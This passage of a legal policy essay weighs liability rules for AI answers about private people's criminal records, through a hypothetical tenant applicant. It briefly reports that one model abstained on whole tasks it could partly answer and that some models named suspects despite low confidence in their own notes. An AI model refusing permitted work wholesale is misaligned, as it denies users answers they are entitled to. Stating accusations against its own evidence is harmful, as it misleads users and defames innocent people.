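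The tool would add the case number and a link. It would not mention the robbery or the shoplifting, or hint that it had left anything out. The FCRA lets a screening company report the dismissed charge until 2028, but the tool should omit it wherever state or local law bars landlords from considering such charges.

A general chatbot that has only a name can't make these comparisons, so its answer should be short:

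> A name is not enough to match a criminal record to a private person. For a rental decision, you can order a report from a background-check company. The applicant would have the right to dispute mistakes in it.

### Seven checks

The background-check rules suggest seven requirements for AI answers about private people. A screening company that uses a language model already has to follow the FCRA. The FCRA probably doesn't cover general chatbots, so even the best-established of these requirements applies to them only by analogy.

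| Check | Closest rule for background-check companies | Status for a general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Match the record on more than a name | Section 1681e(b), as courts applied it to TransUnion and LexisNexis | Existing law by analogy |
| Give a source for every allegation | Section 1681g, which makes a company name its sources if the person asks | Proposal, because the reader would see the sources too |
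| Give the outcome and the date of the check | Section 1681k for job applicants, and the CFPB's withdrawn 2024 opinion for everyone | Existing law by analogy, on weaker authority for tenants |
| Check whether a court or statute has closed the record | The FTC's HireRight case and the same withdrawn opinion | Existing law by analogy, on weaker authority |
| Abstain when the person's identity is unresolved | Section 1681i, which makes a company delete a disputed item it can't verify | Proposal, because the duty would begin before any dispute |
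| Keep a record of what the user saw | Section 1681g, which makes a company name recent recipients | Proposal, because it would cover the wording of each answer |
| Offer a way to dispute the answer | Section 1681i | Existing law by analogy |

How much identifying information a product needs depends on how common the person's name is. Suppose an applicant is one of 2,000 American adults named Daniel Ortiz, their birth dates fall evenly across 60 years, and one in four has a record. About 500 of his namesakes have a record, but the expected number who also share his full birth date is about 0.023.

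Even so, a match on name and birth date would be wrong fairly often. If a nationwide search finds one person's record with the applicant's name and birth date, the chance that it belongs to someone else is about 6 percent (0.75 × 0.023 ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.023), where 0.75 is the chance that the applicant has no record). Also matching a middle name that one in 50 namesakes shares cuts the chance to about 0.14 percent. A regulator could set a maximum for this chance instead of listing the details that every product must compare, so products would need less information about people with rare names.

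A product that already has a source can easily show it. The product can also copy the outcome word for word from the court's entry, which keeps the model from changing "dismissed" to "convicted". Henderson and colleagues discuss such "quotes only" systems as one design option.

When an arrest has no recorded outcome, the product can't add one. Some states limit the release of such arrest records. According to the CFPB's 2024 opinion in the Federal Register, Virginia generally stops releasing them to the public after one year, and Pennsylvania's police stop after three, if no prosecution appears to be pending. An AI product could adopt a similar cutoff for private people, so that it doesn't repeat an arrest from an old newspaper story when the police would no longer disclose it.

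To check for sealing, the product can look up each case in the court's live system on the day it answers. The shoplifting conviction appears on the mugshot site but not on the docket, so the product leaves it out. The CFPB's test was whether the user could still get the record directly from the agency that keeps it. Applying that test to web pages will also exclude some public cases that a court never put online. Those omissions are reasonable when a landlord is asking about a tenant, but not when a reporter is asking about a candidate for governor.

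A system can abstain on part of a question and answer the rest. In the simulated-records test by Semenov and Dorofeev, Claude Fable 5.1 abstained on entire tasks when it could have answered the parts that the records supported. The screening tool should report the assault case and withhold the robbery.

Telling a model to abstain isn't enough, since some models in that test named suspects even when their own notes described low confidence. It would be safer for ordinary software to block any allegation that lacks a matching identifier and a court entry, whatever the model writes.

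Defamation plaintiffs often can't show what anyone else read, which has hurt their cases. Keeping a record of each answer would help. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves (2025) propose that AI companies keep search records for a limited time so that people can prove damage to their reputations. Their summary doesn't specify how long. One year would be a sensible starting point, because the FCRA requires a company to be able to name everyone who got a tenant report in the past year.

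These records would create a privacy risk. To get a better match, Keller has to give the product her applicant's middle name and birth date, and the company then holds a log that connects him with a question about crime. The company could reduce the risk by deleting the birth date after the match and recording only that it matched. But if the log identifies him only as "Daniel Ortiz", the company can't show the applicant the answers about him without also showing him answers about the robber. So the company needs to keep some identifying details, and should store them separately from its advertising and training data.

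If Ortiz does learn of a false answer, he should be able to send the dismissal order to the company and get a decision within a fixed time, such as the FCRA's 30 days. The company could use its log to send Keller the corrected answer and would have to retest the product. The details of a reasonable investigation would come mainly from court decisions like *Cushman*, because the CFPB also withdrew its 2022 circular on investigating disputes (*Withdrawn Guidance*).

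### What each rule would do for Ortiz

A company has little reason to pay for these checks unless skipping them has consequences. The table compares five possible rules, assuming that a general AI product gave Keller the worst of the four answers and that she rejected the application.

| Rule | The other man's robbery | The assault arrest without its dismissal | The expunged shoplifting conviction |
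|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers only | No remedy | No remedy | No remedy |
| Correction after notice | A correction if he finds out, and damages if the company ignores him | Probably nothing, because the newspaper did report the arrest | Probably nothing, because the conviction happened |
| Reasonable procedures | Damages if the company skipped a reasonable check | The same | The same, if the rule includes a check for sealing |
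| Strict liability | Damages without proof of carelessness, if the law covers people who didn't use the product | Depends on whether the law covers misleading statements | Depends on whether the law covers true statements |
| Refusal | Keller gets no answer | Keller gets no answer | Keller gets no answer |

### Disclaimers and corrections

Under a disclaimers-only rule, a company that clearly warns users about errors would not be liable for them. A two-person startup could afford to comply. Keller also knows that she is about to make a decision about someone's home, which the company may not know. A company that didn't fear lawsuits would also have less reason to suppress true answers. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the Supreme Court's concern in *Sullivan* that fear of damages "dampens the vigor and limits the variety of public debate".

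But the error harms Ortiz, who never sees the warning. The warning doesn't help Keller much either, because it gives her no more reason to doubt this answer than any other. *Walters*, the ruling for OpenAI, is weak support for such a rule, because Tedone counts three independent grounds for the decision, and only one concerned how a reader in the journalist's position would have understood the answer. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) is right that early results favored AI developers, but those results came before the rulings against Google in the summer and fall of 2026.

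Lidsky and Daves propose treating companies that both warn users and keep records as distributors, which traditionally are liable for defamatory material only if they knew or had reason to know about it. They argue that the law needs to leave "breathing space" for some AI errors, as it does for some human ones. Their view may become influential because Lidsky is helping to write the American Law Institute's new summary of defamation law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech Unmuted* (2025). Judges often rely on the institute's summaries.

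Spence Purnell of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sets out a detailed version of correction after notice in the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025). He draws on Eugene Volokh's proposal but would let people sue in fewer situations. A company would lose its Section 230 protection only if all five of his conditions were met:

- The model made a concrete false claim that no one can reasonably trace to an existing source.
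- The user did not ask for the accusation or suggest it.
- The company received a notice with the exact prompt and answer, and an explanation of why the claim was false.
- The claim caused actual harm.
- The company failed to act within a reasonable time.

The best argument for this rule is that a company can act on a specific complaint without having to check billions of answers in advance. The company can fix an honest mistake before anyone goes to court, and people can't profit by deliberately prompting a model to produce defamatory statements about them.

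Ortiz would have trouble meeting almost every condition. The robbery came from a real newspaper story, so the company could argue that the model didn't invent it, even though no source connected it to him. If Keller had asked "What was Ortiz convicted of?", the company might say that she suggested the accusation. He also can't supply the exact prompt and answer, because they are on her computer. Requiring companies to keep records would help him get them, but only after he learned that an answer existed.

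Another reason Purnell gives for a light rule is that he expects pure fabrications to decline as the technology improves. This is plausible for invented convictions, but less convincing for namesake errors and missing dismissals, which can occur even when every page the model reads is accurate.

A notice rule can also harm journalism if a convicted robber falsely denies his crime and a company removes a true account of his conviction. Purnell acknowledges that companies would need ways to confirm claimants' identities and verify their complaints. Court documents would help, but if the AI system invented the case, the person it accused would have no documents to send.

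### Reasonable procedures

A reasonable-procedures rule would make companies answer for careless methods, as section 1681e(b) does for background-check companies. Its main advantage is that the duty begins before Ortiz complains. The company could defend itself by showing that it compared identifiers, checked the docket and tested its product, so money spent on prevention would also reduce its legal risk.

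This rule has support from people with different interests. Henderson and colleagues want the law to reward investment in technical safeguards. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, argues that companies deploying AI models owe a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm to reputations. NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed a stricter bill in Illinois but accepted a version of the rule, saying in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois HB5044, the Chatbot Liability Act* (2026) that negligence law properly holds providers accountable for failing to use reasonable care in design, testing and disclosure.

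The main reason to doubt this standard is the record of the background-check industry, which has worked under it for more than fifty years. In Lageson and Stewart's New Jersey study, 74 percent of the charges on participants' commercial reports had no match in their official reports, according to an article cited in the Federal Register. Some of those commercial reports came from an unregulated company, and one person's bad match can add dozens of charges, but the regulated reports were also poor. A standard that depends on private lawsuits may change little if few people discover errors or can afford an expert.

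Checking for sealed records could also be expensive for small developers. Virginia charges screening companies $30,000 a year for access to its sealing orders. If fourteen states charged that much, a startup would pay $420,000 a year for sealing data alone. Large companies could easily afford this, but a startup that couldn't could cover fewer states or buy reports from a company that already has the data.

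In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues more broadly against new technology laws. He thinks that lawmakers can't predict how a technology will develop, and that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. He would rely on general principles that courts apply case by case. His argument is stronger against a fixed list of seven checks than against a general duty of care, which is an old common-law idea. A legislature could reduce these problems by stating the duty in general terms and letting companies use published checks as evidence that they met it.

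Companies might ask for something in return, since the FCRA combined its duties with partial protection from defamation suits. That trade would be reasonable only if the new duties gave people like Ortiz a remedy they could use.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Ortiz would not need to inspect the model or hire an expert to explain what the company should have done. The company could spread the cost across its customers, whereas he has to bear it alone.

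Several recent bills take this approach to chatbots generally. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), introduced in February, would make anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot liable for injuries to users, even if they took reasonable care. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, also classifies chatbots as products. The Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) compares a harmful chatbot to a charger that starts a fire and reports that more than 70 organizations endorse the model bill.

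On October 5, 2026, New Jersey legislators introduced a bill based on it, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Two weeks later, one committee approved the bill and sent it to another. By April, 25 states were considering laws that would expose AI companies to civil claims over chatbots, and three had enacted protections, according to a citizens group's count reported in Hanson (2026), *Citizens Group Says 25 States Are Eyeing AI Chatbot Laws*.

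These bills fit Ortiz's situation badly because he never used the product. The Illinois bill covers injuries to "a user", which it defines as "any natural person". That definition could literally include him, but a court might well read "user" in its ordinary sense. BillTrack50's *NY S05668* (2025) describes a New York bill, in committee since January 2026, about incorrect or misleading information that a chatbot gives a user.

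If only users can sue, the law could make false accusations more likely. Suppose a product omits a tenant's arson conviction and he burns down Keller's building. She could sue the company for the omission, but a tenant it falsely called an arsonist could not sue. The company would then have a financial reason to include every doubtful match. Any strict liability law for legal histories should cover the person the answer describes.

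NetChoice argues that strict liability suits a defective brake pad but not an AI system, because no one can predict all the ways an answer might cause harm. This objection is good against a law covering every kind of injury, but weaker for legal histories, where background-check companies have been making the same few mistakes for decades. NetChoice also complains that the Illinois definition of a chatbot could cover a Google results page, but some of the best-documented false accusations came from summaries on those pages.

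English defamation law shows that liability without intent can coexist with free speech. Binns and Edwards describe libel there as strict liability, limited by defenses such as honest opinion. The Illinois bill has no comparable defenses and doesn't require a false statement. If someone lost an apartment because a chatbot accurately reported their felony, they could argue that the chatbot had injured them.

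Strict liability would most likely lead companies to stop answering these questions. A company earns very little from one answer about Daniel Ortiz, and a mistake could cost it thousands of dollars.

### Refusing all questions about private people

A company could also refuse to answer such questions, by choice or because the law required it. For someone like Ortiz, refusing would work better than the other four rules. It is cheap, prevents all three errors in the worst answer, requires no birth dates and doesn't reveal which records a court has closed. Keller could still order a background report, and the FCRA would then require her to tell Ortiz if she rejected him because of it.

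This disadvantages people with better reasons to ask. A local reporter may want to know whether the manager of a nursing home has a conviction for elder abuse. The manager is probably a private person by most definitions, but the story may matter a great deal to residents' families. A tenant might want to know whether Keller has illegally evicted anyone. If Ortiz runs for the school board next year, the company will have to decide when he stops being a private person.

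Some of this over-refusal is avoidable. A product can decline to search for a private person's record and still summarize a court file that a reporter uploads, because the reporter has already identified the case. The summary should quote the important parts of the file, since the dispute in *Walters* began with a summary of a real lawsuit. The product can also explain how to request a file from the courthouse. The reporter loses some time, but a newspaper would have to check the official record before publishing anyway.

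Refusal by default is the best of the five rules for a general chatbot given only a person's name. Reasonable procedures make more sense for a product that searches court records and sells the results, because refusing would defeat its purpose and its customers can supply the identifiers. Both should also correct errors after notice, since neither refusals nor checks will work every time.

### Developer, deployer and user

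Legislators disagree about which companies should be liable. The Illinois bill would cover everyone who creates or distributes a chatbot. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, a New York bill on chatbots that give legal or other professional advice would hold the deployer liable and exempt a developer that merely licenses the technology. The New York bill would also bar deployers from avoiding liability by disclosing that the chatbot isn't human. The proposed AI LEAD Act would extend liability to deployers who substantially alter or misuse an AI system, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

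*Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes dividing responsibility among all three parties. Developers would face greater liability after being notified of a specific false output, deployers would have to take care appropriate to the context, and users would be liable under a version of the actual malice standard. Lidsky and Daves would be stricter with users, treating someone who negligently spreads an AI falsehood like a careless journalist who repeats an unreliable source. Their approach suits Ortiz's case better, because private people generally don't have to prove actual malice against anyone else who defames them.

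Responsibility should mostly follow control. Suppose a startup built Keller's screening tool on another company's model.

| What went wrong | Who should mainly answer |
|---|---|
| The tool searched by name alone and found the robber | The startup, which chose what to compare |
| The court entry gave the dismissal, but the model wrote "convicted" | The startup, which could have copied the entry, and the developer if it hid a known tendency to make this error |
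| Ortiz proved the error to the developer, whose next model repeated it | The developer |
| The tool reported that it could not confirm a match, and Keller rejected him for the robbery anyway | Keller |

One practical advantage of New York's approach, which exempts developers, is that Ortiz would know whom to sue. But the startup can't inspect or retrain the model. A fair division of responsibility would require developers to tell deployers how often their models misstate outcomes or confuse people who share a name, and to pass on corrections they have confirmed. This would also address the CFPB's 2024 warning that a correction at one background-check company might not reach the hundreds of others.

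The rules for users have a gap. If Keller rents to someone else without repeating the accusation, defamation law doesn't apply to her. Legislators could close the gap by extending the FCRA's notice rule to require landlords and employers to tell applicants when an AI answer contributed to a rejection, and to give them a copy of the answer. Keller could ignore the new rule, as some landlords ignore the existing one.

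### Should duties rise with the stakes?

Both the FCRA and the EU's AI Act impose more duties when a decision could deprive someone of a job or a loan. The same approach makes sense for AI answers. A product marketed to landlords for screening tenants should have to perform all seven checks, whereas a general chatbot could meet most of its duty by declining to match records to names.

A company often can't tell why someone is asking. Keller, for example, could say she was writing a novel. The company's legal duties should therefore depend on evidence it has or could easily get, including how it advertises the product and whether a business customer submits hundreds of names a month. If a user mentions a rental application, the product should apply the stricter rules for the rest of the conversation.

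Some duties should apply however the summary is used. A false murder accusation can ruin someone's life even if a neighbor asked out of curiosity, so no product should accuse a private person of a crime without a source that identifies that person.

Purnell suggests that what counts as reasonable should also vary with the size of the company. That is fair for deadlines and paperwork, but size is a poor reason to relax the checks on identity and outcomes, because Ortiz loses the same apartment whether the error came from a startup or from Google.
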